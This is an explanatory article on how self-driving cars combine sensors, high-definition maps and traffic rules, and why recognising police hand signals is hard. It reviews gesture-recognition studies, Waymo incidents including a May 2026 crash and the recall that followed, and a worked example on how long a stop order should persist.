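# Perception failures in self-driving cars: traffic-control gestures, snow-covered lane markings and outdated maps

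## How does a self-driving car work out where it may drive?

A self-driving car can drive without a human at the wheel. Its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do the driving, works out where the car may drive from live sensor data, a stored map, and the traffic rules. On most roads these agree, but they disagree when a police officer waves traffic through a red light, when snow covers the lane markings, or when a road crew has rebuilt a junction since the map was last updated.

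A self-driving car may disobey a police officer's signal to stop for different reasons. The software may mistake the officer for a pedestrian waiting to cross, which is a perception failure. It may also detect the officer and classify the raised palm correctly, but drive on because the light is green. This second case is usually called a perception failure too, although better cameras would not fix it. Telling the two cases apart requires a basic understanding of the parts inside the car, which can be introduced using an ordinary junction with traffic lights.

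### Coming up to the lights

Suppose the car has to turn left at a junction where its road has two lanes, one for going straight and one for turning left. The left-turn lane has its own arrow signal.

The sixth-generation system from Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, senses its surroundings with 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. Waymo (2024) put the system's range at up to 500 metres. The cameras capture colour and lettering. No other sensor on the car can replace them at a junction, because the state of a standard traffic light is purely visual information (Fairfield and Urmson, 2011, *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*).

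Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a cloud of three-dimensional points. It supplies its own light, so it works on a dark road. Waymo (2026) relies on lidar and radar when rain, grime or ice limits a camera's view. Radar works in roughly the same way as lidar, but with radio waves. It measures the speed of other vehicles as well as their distance, and it penetrates heavy rain, fog and dust, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

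Overlapping sensors also let the car check one sensor's data against another's. A camera may detect a stop sign that is only a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus. Waymo (2021) described using lidar to rule out such signs, since the laser measurements show a window or a bus where the sign would be.

Perception turns raw sensor data into information the driving program can use: a cyclist 20 metres ahead, a lane line, a red arrow, a stretch of free road. Localisation estimates the car's own position and heading. Satellite positioning alone is not enough for this, because it is unreliable in tunnels and between tall buildings, and an error of a couple of metres can put the car in the wrong lane. The software therefore matches live sensor data against the stored map to find the position where the kerbs and poles around the car line up with the mapped ones. Zhu, Alrashid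 and colleagues report in *On the Ecosystem of High-Definition (HD) Maps* that one map-matching method, HDMI-Loc, had a median error of 0.3 metres over an 11-kilometre drive.

### What the map supplies

That stored map is a high-definition (HD) map, accurate to centimetres or decimetres, whereas an ordinary digital map is accurate to metres. Waymo's *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016) lists the height of a kerb, the width of a junction and the exact location of a traffic light among the details in its maps. Waymo's staff first manually drive sensor-equipped cars down every street. The company then processes the laser scans, adds context such as speed limits, lane lines and signals, and tests the map before sending it to the fleet (Waymo, 2020).

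Lanelet2, an open-source map format that Zhu and colleagues describe, records traffic rules as well as geometry. It has three layers. The physical layer holds the visible features of a junction, such as paint, kerbs and signal heads. The relational layer joins these features into lanes and attaches rules to them, so that two painted lines and an arrow become a left-turn lane governed by that arrow. The topological layer, which software infers from the relational layer, records which lane leads into which.

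A program can use this material to compute where the car may go. *One Stack to Rule them All* (2024) describes a research driving system that turns the lanes and their traffic rules into polygons on the ground. The polygon includes the neighbouring lane if the rules permit a lane change, and the planner looks for paths only inside the polygon.

The car's sensors can detect some of this on the spot, but a lorry in the next lane may hide the stop line until the car has almost reached it (a problem called occlusion), and other features are too far ahead to detect. Zhu, Alrashid and colleagues (2021), in *On Construction and Applications of High-Definition (HD) Maps*, give blocked and distant objects as a reason for using maps. Maps also contain information that sensors can't detect at any distance. Many junctions have no lines painted through the middle, so drivers rely on convention to get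 from the left-turn lane to the correct exit lane. Waymo (2020) gives an example of a map recording what other drivers must do. The map shows that traffic on a side road faces a stop sign, so the self-driving car can recognise early that a vehicle approaching too fast to stop is a danger.

Matching traffic lights to lanes shows the difficulty best. Monninger, Weber and Staab (2023) wrote in *Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment* that no system could do this reliably enough while driving, because junction layouts vary too much and software does not consistently recognize the arrows inside the lamps. If the software assigns an extra signal to the left-turn lane, the car may stop at a green light. Missing the signal that does apply is worse, because the car may then run a red light.

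Mapmakers have therefore paired signals with lanes by hand. Monninger and colleagues looked for a cheaper method based on how human drivers behave. It starts by pairing every signal with every lane, and drops a pairing only after a statistically significant number of cars in that lane have driven through while the signal was red. They did not consider the method fit for deployment. Their judgement about live systems is now three years old, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that produces high-definition maps itself, so the gap may well have narrowed.

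A map can go out of date as soon as the survey car has left. Waymo now calls its map a "prior", meaning a starting estimate that live evidence can revise, and uses it as one more input alongside the sensors. A program that treated the map as fixed could not respond to a lane that no longer exists.

### From the scene to the steering wheel

The prediction software then forecasts where the surrounding road users will be over the next several seconds. Here, the oncoming van will probably carry straight on and the cyclist may move left. The planner chooses a path and a speed that fit those forecasts, the lane and the signal, and the control software turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. While the arrow is red, the planner's path ends at the stop line. When the arrow turns green, the planner extends the path through the junction, unless the prediction software forecasts that the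 van will run its own red light.

In this description, the system is a series of separate modules. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), this design dominated the field for more than two decades. It is convenient because engineers can debug, improve and replace each module separately. After an incident, they can check whether the perception module's output included the officer at all.

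When a self-driving car has separate perception and planning modules, the weak points are the connections between them. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers may tune a perception module to detection scores that have little to do with planning, and that the planner may work from abstractions that discard information in the original sensor data. For example, if perception reports a police officer directing traffic only as "pedestrian, standing, 12 metres ahead", the planner never receives the gesture.

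An end-to-end model uses one network to learn the whole mapping from sensor data to a path, or directly to steering and speed commands, so engineers don't have to choose in advance which labels an officer directing traffic must fit. Tesla adopted this approach in 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a neural network. Nebot and Berrio Perez say that such models, trained on millions of hours of driving, respond appropriately to construction zones and bad weather without being explicitly programmed to do so, though they base this on what they call early operational evidence.

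Waymo objects that it is hard to find out how a pure end-to-end system reached a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that such systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. It seems right to caution, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) does, that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour the company with the longest head start, and that faster progress in AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

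In practice, the designs have converged. Guan and colleagues observe that many systems now called end-to-end keep structured intermediate steps but, unlike in the old pipeline, developers train those steps to improve the final driving. Waymo trains its model end to end but has it output explicit objects and road layout, and a separate onboard layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

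Waymo has also added a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, to reason about unusual scenes, and gives an officer's hand signals at a crash site as an example. Waymo says this model is too slow to control the car in real time. The checking layer can also cause problems here, since an officer may order something that traffic law otherwise forbids.

### With and without a human driver

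SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The important distinction here is between driver assistance (up to Level 2), where a human must supervise throughout, and driverless operation (Levels 4 and 5), where nobody in the car has to. At Level 3, the system drives but may ask the human to take over.

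Driver-assistance systems and driverless cars can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and choose lanes all the way to a destination, but the driver remains responsible and must be ready to intervene at once. If the system misreads an officer's gesture, the driver can interpret it and take over. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so its software must either interpret the gesture correctly or detect that it cannot.

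Four more terms come up constantly:

- The **operational design domain (ODD)** is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the makers designed the system to drive. A robotaxi whose ODD excludes snow should not be out in it.
- A **minimal risk condition** is the stable, stopped state that the car seeks when it cannot safely continue. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of the same standard, gives two triggers for this fallback, a relevant system failure and an exit from the ODD.
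- **Remote assistance** is advice or permission that a distant human gives to the car without steering it continuously. SAE's 2021 revision set it apart from remote driving, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced training requirements for both jobs.
- An **edge case** is a situation that is rare in driving data but that the system must still handle safely. Rare is relative to the size of the fleet: Waymo drives millions of miles a week, and says that it meets one-in-a-million events weekly.

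### The same junction, changed three ways

A police officer in the middle of the junction may beckon the left-turn lane forward against its red arrow. This is manual traffic control, the direction of traffic by a person, and it overrides signals and signs. The camera data are still accurate and the map still pairs the right arrow with the right lane, but the rule that red means stop no longer applies. The only evidence of the gesture comes from the live sensors, because the map doesn't show an officer who has just arrived. The ADS can fail by missing the gesture, or by recognising it but still obeying the red arrow.

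When snow covers the road, the painted lines disappear from the camera images, but the lanes stay where they were. The car should therefore rely on its map for the position of the lanes, provided it can still locate itself by matching features that the snow has left uncovered, such as signal poles and building fronts. It should rely on its sensors for everything else. For example, it should treat a ridge of ploughed snow across a mapped lane as an obstacle, whatever the map shows.

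In summer, a road crew widens the pavement and builds a new kerb across the old left-turn lane. The map still shows the lane, but the lidar detects a kerb in the middle of it. The car should rely on its live sensors over the map. Avoiding the kerb is easier than working out which lane, if any, the car may now turn left from, because everything the map records about the old lane, including its stop line and arrow, is also out of date.

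After either snowfall or roadworks, the camera can fail to find a lane line that appears on the map. The software should rely on the map after snowfall but not after roadworks, so a fixed rule that always favours the map or always favours the sensors will be wrong in one of the two cases. The software needs another clue to why the map and sensors disagree, such as a white road surface or a new kerb.

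## Why are traffic-control gestures hard to read?

A human driver usually understands at once when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Software has to find the person, decide whether that person has authority over traffic, estimate the person's pose, classify the movement over time, work out whom the gesture addresses, and then interpret it. *Autonomous vehicle detection of and response to traffic officer presence* (Delp and Caveney, 2017), a Toyota patent, presents a similar flowchart, but it describes a design rather than a tested system.

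Small errors at each step add up. A program that got each of the six steps right 97% of the time would get the whole sequence right only 83% of the time, if the errors were independent. Most published scores cover only pose and movement. Researchers choose videos of somebody directing traffic, so the scores don't measure whether a program can tell who the person is and whether the car should obey.

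### Deciding who is in charge

Finding the person in the junction is the most routine step in reading a traffic-control gesture, because self-driving cars detect pedestrians all the time. It fails for ordinary reasons, such as a van hiding the officer. Working out whether that person has the authority to direct traffic is harder, because many kinds of people may do so. *Authorized Traffic Controller Hand Gesture Recognition for Situation-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Mishra, Kim and colleagues, 2021) lists police officers, military police, construction workers and private traffic controllers, and notes that their clothing differs from country to country.

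The same paper describes a street where a controller holds up a hand to stop a car at a green light because of a large pothole ahead. Nearby, a pedestrian waves to a friend, another uses a phone, and a cyclist waves an arm. A program that recognises anybody's gestures could mistake the bystanders' movements for orders. Mishra and colleagues therefore use an object detector to find the controller first, and analyse only that person's hands. But if the detector misses a road worker in an unfamiliar jacket, the later steps never receive her signal.

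Delp and Caveney would also use the surroundings as evidence, because a dead traffic light, cones, construction equipment or a school crossing makes it more likely that a person with a raised arm is directing traffic. That should help at roadworks, but it helps less when an officer overrides a working signal at an otherwise normal junction, or when a passer-by without a uniform starts directing traffic after a crash. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) proposes adding microphones, since a whistle or siren is a further clue that something unusual is happening and that a gesture may be meant for the car.

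### Turning video into a moving skeleton

Most gesture recognisers classify a series of stick figures rather than the camera images themselves. A pose-estimation network first marks a fixed set of keypoints, often 17, on the officer's body in each video frame. The keypoints include the shoulders, elbows, wrists and hips, and joining them produces a stick figure. The stick figures leave out the officer's face and clothing, so a recogniser trained on a few people has a better chance of working on others.

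*RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) classifies the signals of the Chinese traffic police. It describes each joint in each frame by five numbers: its horizontal and vertical position, the pose network's confidence in that position, and the joint's horizontal and vertical speed. It measures positions from the centre of the torso and divides them by the size of the torso, so an officer standing twice as far away produces roughly the same numbers. The classifier receives the last 32 frames, about two seconds of video, and gives a new answer every four frames. It doesn't use later frames because a car can't wait for them before acting.

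The classifier is usually one of a few types of neural network. A recurrent network processes the skeletons in order and retains information from earlier ones. A graph network treats the joints as points connected by bones and passes information between connected joints, so it can learn how a wrist, elbow and shoulder move together. A transformer compares all the frames and learns which matter most. Li and colleagues combine a graph network with a layer that detects patterns over time.

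Timing matters because different signals can pass through the same pose. *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) measured this on informal gestures by pedestrians, using 180 short outdoor videos sorted into "stop", "go", "thank and greet" and "no gesture", and 76 features computed from the keypoints. The classifier was right 83% of the time with only position features, such as the average height of a hand, 67% with only speed and acceleration, and 87% with all the features.

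Most of the gain came from "stop", where accuracy rose from 59% to 71%. A raised hand can mean "stop" or "thank you", and the hand's movement helps to tell them apart. The percentages fit a test set of 54 videos, 17 of them showing "stop". If so, the improvement on "stop" is only two videos. Even the better classifier missed more than a quarter of the stop gestures, a high miss rate for the signal that matters most to safety.

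Some researchers classify single images, without extracting a skeleton or using a sequence of frames. In *FDMB-YOLOv11*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a standard object detector, YOLOv11n, on Chinese police signals. It recognised no left-turn signals correctly, because it labelled them as right turns. After the researchers changed several parts of the network, it reached a precision of 98% (the share of its detections that were correct) and a recall of 93% (the share of real gestures that it detected) in normal light. So a single image can be enough to recognise a standard signal with a distinctive pose. It is less reliable for a beckoning wave, because a hand halfway through the wave may look just like a hand held up to stop traffic.

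### What distance, darkness and gloves take away

The wrists and elbows convey most of the meaning of a police signal, but they are small and move fast, so they are among the first details lost in a poor image. Distance alone removes much of the detail. An officer who is 300 pixels tall in the image at 10 metres is only 60 pixels tall at 50 metres, and her hand is then six or seven pixels long. Dividing by torso size corrects the skeleton's scale but can't restore the missing detail.

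Li and colleagues tested poor light by darkening video frames and running the pose network on them again. Their macro-F1 score was 81% on the darkened frames and 88% on frames with artificial motion blur, compared with 92% on the original videos. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the 92% comes from the full test set and the other two scores come from excerpts of three videos. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 averages it over all the commands, so a rare command counts as much as a common one.

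Some gesture-recognition software partly compensates for poor light by giving less weight to joints that its pose network is unsure about. *mm-TPG* instead uses millimetre-wave radar, which doesn't need light, to recognise police gestures.

Gloves cause a subtler error, in which software confuses the palm with the back of the hand. Traffic controllers almost everywhere wear gloves, and the direction of the palm can change the meaning of a signal. Mishra and colleagues found that a hand detector could tell the two sides of a bare hand apart but produced the same output for both sides of a gloved hand, because gloves cover the skin texture and other landmarks it relied on. They therefore fitted a three-dimensional model of the hand to the image, so that the software could infer the palm's direction from the shape of the whole hand.

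A 17-point skeleton ends at the wrist or the hand, so it doesn't include the baton, flag or sign a person is holding. Delp and Caveney give examples from road work in which the meaning depends on the object. A worker who holds a flag out from her body is stopping traffic, and a worker who moves the flag up and down through a quarter circle is warning drivers to take care. A worker holding up a stop sign and a worker holding up a "slow" sign may have their arms in the same position, although the first is stopping drivers and the second is letting them through. To distinguish them, the software must also read the sign and combine the result with the pose.

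Reading the sign isn't always enough either. In another of the patent's examples, a crossing guard faces a group of children and holds a stop sign sideways against his body. This means the children should wait and the car may go. A program that detected the word "stop" but ignored which way the guard was facing would wrongly conclude that the car should stop.

### Whom does the gesture address?

A traffic light faces one road, but an officer in the middle of a junction controls several at once. When she stretches both arms out to the sides, she stops the traffic in front of her and behind her and lets the traffic on either side go. The correct label for the gesture therefore depends on where the car is.

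Delp and Caveney propose using the directions of an officer's torso and head to work out who a gesture is meant for. In their examples, a raised right palm stops the traffic the officer is facing. Her left arm, stretched out at chest height with the back of the hand showing, stops the traffic behind her. If her torso is turned to one side, a beckoning wave may be meant for cars approaching from that side.

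This can show which road an officer is signalling to, but it is less useful for telling apart two lanes on the same road. In the earlier example, where an officer beckons the left-turn lane forward against its red arrow, cars in the next lane see her from almost the same angle. They have to infer from her pointing finger, her gaze or the movement of other cars that the signal isn't for them. Officers also combine signals, for example holding one driver back with one hand while waving another through with the other.

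### The same wave in another country

Even when a system recognises a movement correctly, it must also know what the movement means, and traffic-control signals differ between countries. The German signals in the best-known research dataset give three commands: stop, go and clear the junction. Chinese traffic police use eight, including separate signals for changing lanes, pulling over and waiting to turn left. A recogniser trained on the German signals has no category for "wait to turn left", so it can only ignore the signal or assign it to the wrong command.

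Mishra and colleagues compared the signals used in India, Britain, China and Singapore and judged the differences small enough to build a common set. That set may work for the basic commands, but it doesn't cover the improvised gestures of road workers and officers, who also nod, point, shrug and wave impatiently. Mahdi and colleagues describe similar variation among pedestrians, who may ask a car to stop by raising a hand, stretching out an arm, or moving both arms up and down. Their four categories are deliberately broad so that they work across regions, but this means they group quite different movements together.

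### Training on a few people, testing on others

The German signals come from a dataset that Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2020) published with *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles*. The researchers were not permitted to stage traffic control on public roads, so they marked out junctions with coloured discs in a closed area. Five people took turns directing imaginary cars there while wearing a suit with 17 motion sensors. The researchers recorded 250 sequences of 16 to 90 seconds, about 140 minutes in total.

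The actors followed a light script that set which car to stop or release next. They learned the standard signals first, and in later repetitions they could also use their own gestures. The researchers also had the actors rub their hands, look at a watch or put on sunglasses, so that a recogniser would have to learn to ignore these movements. They then converted each recording to the viewpoints of the cars involved, which gave 550 perspectives, each with its own labels.

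Wiederer and colleagues tested eight kinds of network in two demanding ways. In one test, they trained on four of the actors and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each actor had been left out once. In the other, they held back all the sequences seen from one direction. Testing on an unseen actor matters because everyone gestures a little differently. A network tested on someone who also appears in its training videos can score well by learning that person's habits, but a car on the road will mostly meet officers who were not in its training data.

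The best network, a recurrent one, labelled 87% of the moments correctly for an unseen person, with an F1 score of 78%. Results for an unseen viewpoint were almost the same. The researchers then filmed five sequences with a real car at a real T-junction, and estimated the skeletons from camera images instead of a sensor suit. The same network's F1 score fell to 61%, and that of another type of network fell from 74% to 35%. Wiederer and colleagues attributed the decline to errors in the estimated skeletons. The test was still fairly easy, since one of the five original actors also appeared in the new sequences. The researchers retrained the networks without that person's recordings to keep the comparison fair, but the person was still a project volunteer rather than an officer whom the car met by chance.

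Chinese researchers were working on the eight police commands at about the same time. In 2020, J. He and colleagues published a recogniser that, according to Li and colleagues, combined a pose network, skeleton measurements and a recurrent classifier. *Visual Hand Gesture Recognition with Deep Learning* (2025), a review, lists what is apparently their dataset as 21 videos with 3,354 gestures. A survey, *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), is more critical of a set of 21 videos of the eight commands, in which people imitate officers, some of them indoors or on a pavement.

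Li and colleagues report the best recent results on Chinese signals, using about two and a half hours of labelled video. Their recogniser was right 93% of the time, with a macro-F1 of 92%. The macro-F1 is more informative because the officers spend most of the time not signalling, which inflates accuracy. A program that always answered "no gesture" would have been right 57% of the time, but its macro-F1 would have been only 8%.

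The results for individual commands are more worrying. "Stop" had the lowest F1 score, 86%. The recogniser missed 9% of the moments when the officer was signalling "stop", and 19% of its "stop" detections were wrong. Li and colleagues point out that it nearly always classified the missed signals as "no gesture" and hardly ever as a command to move, a more dangerous error that they had trained it to avoid. But this is only reassuring if the car has another reason to stop. If the light is green, a car that detects no gesture will drive on, just as it would if it had read the signal as "go".

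How hard a command is to recognise seems to depend on how people perform it and when researchers say it begins, so "stop" may not be difficult in itself. In Wiederer and colleagues' tests, most networks recognised "stop" better than "go", probably because the actors nearly always held "stop" still and usually waved for "go". Li and colleagues found that most of their errors occurred close to the moments when the officer changed signals.

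A recogniser's measured speed also depends on when a command is labelled as starting. Li and colleagues' recogniser gave its first correct answer an average of 0.15 seconds after a command began, not counting the time for estimating the pose or braking. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites another system that was right almost 97% of the time and took about 0.625 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 9 metres. Both delays seem short enough for a car that is already slowing down, but the 0.15-second figure may be too low. The labels in the 21 imitation videos deliberately start late, to give a program more time to gather evidence, and Li and colleagues' videos may well come from the same collection. If they do, the real delay is longer than 0.15 seconds, and the 93% accuracy applies to imitated signals.

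Li and colleagues also don't say whether the people in their test videos appear in the training videos. This makes their results hard to compare with the German ones, and their higher score may be partly due to an easier test.

### Asking a vision-language model

No dataset of this size can cover every gesture a road worker might invent. Vision-language models, such as the one Waymo uses for unusual scenes, might avoid this problem because they could have learned what a beckoning hand means without special training.

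In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested the vision-language models VideoLLaMA2, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2. One actor performed gestures such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow" in front of a white wall, one to two metres from the camera. The researchers cut the videos into eight-frame clips, each about a quarter of a second long, and asked the models to choose among nine meanings.

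The F1 scores were 14%, 17% and 39%. Qwen2 answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 pieces, and VideoLLaMA2 answered "hail", as in hailing a taxi, for 53 of them. Even VideoLLaMA3, the best of the three, confused "reverse" with "stop". Both gestures involve open palms facing the driver, but they differ in the pushing movement.

The models' poor results are partly due to the test. Captions written by licensed drivers scored only 70% by the same method, and Bossen and colleagues suspect that eight frames are often too few to interpret a gesture. But using the whole video didn't help in the example they printed, which showed a "reverse" gesture. Qwen2 described a person waving hello or goodbye while walking past, and VideoLLaMA2 still output "stop".

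In an informal trial, the researchers also showed ChatGPT-4o a picture of a girl walking in front of a car with her arms at her sides. The model described her as raising an arm to wave or point. A self-driving car that made this mistake could be as dangerous as one that missed a real gesture.

These results are too old to settle whether the approach can work. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers tested only models that run on a single graphics card without an internet connection. Vision-language models have improved greatly since then. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, published in February 2026, still concluded that models working from vision alone were not reliable enough for safety-critical decisions, but it relied on the same pilot study. The results do show that a model can describe a street scene fluently and still misread the one gesture that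 matters, so a developer needs to test gesture recognition separately.

### What acted gestures leave out

Gestures acted for a camera are easier to recognize than those on the road because the camera has a clear view, there is only one person to watch, and the gesture usually comes from a known list. Mahdi and colleagues used videos cropped around a single pedestrian and trimmed to the frames containing the gesture, so their classifier didn't have to find the person or detect when the gesture began. The actors in Wiederer and colleagues' study didn't use whistles or paddles.

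Bossen and colleagues also collected much more realistic footage by driving a Tesla around a town during a bicycle race, recording 18 videos of police officers at junctions. In some, one officer stands idly beside a few cones. In others, police vehicles block a junction that has traffic lights while several officers direct the cars together, mixing official and casual gestures. The researchers published the videos without labels and did not score the models on them.

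Real traffic control is also a two-way exchange. If a car hesitates, the officer repeats the signal, makes it larger, walks towards the car or gives up and waves somebody else through. A recorded actor can't respond to the car, so a score on recorded video is weak evidence of whether the car and the officer would eventually communicate successfully. It is also weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur in traffic. Li and colleagues' recogniser detected a command in 6% of the moments when the officer was giving no command. A car that passes thousands of pedestrians a day would need a far lower rate, or a very reliable way of ruling out people who aren't directing traffic.

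### Did Waymo's car read the officer's hand?

In February 2019 Waymo published a video of one of its cars at a junction in Tempe, Arizona, where the traffic lights were out and a police officer was directing traffic. The car stops, waits and then drives through. Glon wrote in the Digital Trends article *Waymo's self-driving prototype obeys a traffic cop's hand signals* that the car could recognize the officer's hand signals to stop or go.

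Brad Templeton (2019), in *Waymo shows off how it obeys a cop redirecting traffic*, noted that sceptics had long used police directing traffic as their standard example of what self-driving cars could not handle. An anonymous commenter replied that Waymo's video didn't prove much. The officer had beckoned, but the junction was also clear of cross traffic, and a car in the next lane was already halfway across. Drivers at a broken traffic light must stop and then go when it is safe, so a car following that rule would have done the same thing without understanding the officer's gesture. The commenter granted that the software probably had to recognise the person as an officer, since otherwise it would have given way to them as a pedestrian.

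Templeton saw no reason for Waymo to mislead anyone, and pointed to the company's statement that the car waits for the officer's signal. He thought a well-designed car would also use other clues, and would hesitate to obey an order that led to a collision. In an update, he mentioned a report, which he could not confirm, that the car had detected the signal and then waited for approval from Waymo's remote operations centre. If so, the car in the video could recognise a gesture but did not yet act on it without approval.

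The commenter's objection is a good one because it applies to any single recording of a car doing the right thing. The commenter suggested a more telling case, in which an officer waves the car through without a stop, so that the gesture conflicts with the rule for broken lights. A tester could also repeat the scene with the same traffic and change only the officer's signal. There is now better evidence than the video. *When Stopping Fails* cites a review by the testing company TÜV SÜD, according to which certain commercial robotaxis respond to police gestures.

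A later incident in Phoenix is just as hard to interpret. A Waymo passenger filmed a motorcycle officer signalling to the car to turn round at a road closed for a parade. The car first stopped in the road. *TikTok user @johnnyromano3 captures moment Waymo robotaxi is confused by traffic cop* quotes the company as saying that the car then pulled aside, made a multi-point turn and left the blocked lane within 90 seconds of the encounter. The passenger thought the car had turned in response to the officer. But it had already tried another street to get past the parade, so it may have turned because the road was blocked. "Turn round" is not among the three German commands or the eight Chinese ones, so a recogniser trained on either set could not have labelled the gesture correctly.

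## What should the car do once it has read a signal?

A car can still do the wrong thing after its gesture recogniser correctly reports that an officer has told its lane to stop. The planner has to rank the order above lights and signs, apply it to the right lane, keep it in force while the officer attends to other traffic, and work out when it ends. In May 2026 a Waymo robotaxi stopped for a police officer, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and then drove into the junction and collided with another vehicle. Waymo later issued a recall that appears to cover its entire US fleet.

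### Adding an order to the plan

An officer's order can change the planner's path just as a traffic light does. A stop order ends the path at the stop line even if the light is green, and a go order extends the path through the junction even if the light is red. The order should override only the light, not collision avoidance, so if a cyclist is still crossing when the officer beckons, the car should wait.

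An officer's order therefore ranks above traffic lights and signs but below collision avoidance. A separate checking layer like Waymo's needs the same ranking, or it will reject the planned path when an officer waves the car through a red light.

Ranking errors can also occur when no officer is present. In June 2026 Waymo reported one to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars could enter freeway roadworks at speed because the software either wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the roadworks.

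The planner also needs to store who an order was for. If an officer beckons the left-turn lane forward, a car in that lane may turn left against its red arrow, but it may not go straight. If the car changes lanes before reaching the stop line, the permission no longer applies.

A stop order normally holds until somebody ends it, even if the officer lowers her arm and turns to face another road, so the car should keep waiting when its recogniser reports "no gesture". A go order covers one trip through the junction and expires within seconds, because the officer will soon release another road.

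### The crash of 8 May 2026

The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid has summarised what Waymo told NHTSA about the crash. On 8 May a Waymo car was approaching a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled to it to stop, and it stopped at the stop line. Cross traffic then temporarily hid the officer from the car. When the junction appeared clear, the car entered it and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstacle.

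A crash report from Austin, Texas, probably describes the same collision. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026), a copy of Waymo's report to NHTSA, a driverless Waymo Jaguar was heading west at 10:01 on a cloudy May morning when it approached a junction where police officers were directing traffic. It stopped, then entered after cross traffic had cleared. A southbound car also entered, as one of the officers had directed. The robotaxi slowed to give way, but the front left of the other car struck its front right side. Nobody reported an injury, but both vehicles needed towing. The report lists a speed of 8 mph (13 km/h).

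The Austin report and TecnoAndroid both describe a robotaxi that stopped at a police-controlled junction in May 2026, waited for cross traffic, moved off and collided with a crossing vehicle. These similarities suggest that they describe the same crash, but the available details don't confirm it. The copy of the Austin report omits the day and street names and doesn't mention a stop signal, a hidden officer or an obstacle. TecnoAndroid doesn't name the city.

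If the two accounts describe the same crash, the Austin report adds that the other driver was following police directions. The officers were holding back traffic on the robotaxi's road to let southbound traffic go, so the stop order was almost certainly still in force when the robotaxi moved. The comparison also shows how easily a researcher searching crash reports for disobeyed hand signals could miss one. On its own, the Austin report describes a car that stopped, waited for a gap and gave way too late.

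It is less clear what went wrong inside the software. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* attributes the crash to the car having apparently forgotten the order, and TecnoAndroid offers much the same explanation, but both are journalists' interpretations of the filing. The software may have discarded the order as soon as the officer disappeared from view, in which case it needed to keep the order in memory. It may also have stored the order but cancelled it when the junction looked clear, in which case it needed a stricter rule for ending orders.

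Alternatively, the software may have given the gesture the wrong meaning. The robotaxi stopped and then went when the way looked clear, as drivers do at a broken traffic light. If its software treated an officer's raised hand as a temporary stop sign, the car could have driven off too early even with the gesture still stored in its memory.

The car's second problem was that the junction looked clear only because an obstacle hid the other vehicle. A planner can allow for this by assuming that any space its sensors can't see may contain a moving car. The car would then edge forward until it had a better view, slowly enough to stop at once. This precaution might have prevented the collision even after the software had lost the officer's order to stop, but the car would still have disobeyed that order by edging forward.

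Waymo filed recall 26E087 on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, which can be a software update sent to the cars remotely. Waymo had begun sending the update in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

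TecnoAndroid attributes the late disclosure partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. The Straits Times says the update is meant to improve how the cars respond to commands from police and other emergency personnel. Neither outlet describes what Waymo changed, so it is unclear whether the company gave the software a longer memory, a stricter rule for when an order ends or more caution about hidden space.

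### How long should a stop order last?

A car can't treat a stop order as permanent, because officers leave and traffic lights come back on. It can keep a running estimate of the probability that the order is still in force, and compare the expected loss from starting with that from waiting. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

Suppose the car is only 95% sure that an officer has told it to stop, because its recogniser makes mistakes. A lorry then hides the officer. Each second, there is a 5% chance that she ends the order, so the car multiplies its belief that the order still stands by 0.95. After four seconds, the belief is 0.95 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.77.

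Suppose that starting while the order is still in force is 100 times as bad as waiting one more second for no reason. If the needless second counts as a loss of 1 unit, the expected loss from starting is 100 × 0.77, or 77 units. Waiting is wasteful only if the order has already ended, which has a probability of 0.23. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.23 units, so the car should wait.

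| Seconds hidden | Belief that the order still holds | Expected cost of starting | Expected cost of waiting one more second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 95 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 77 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 57 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.04 | 4.4 | 0.96 |
| 89 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

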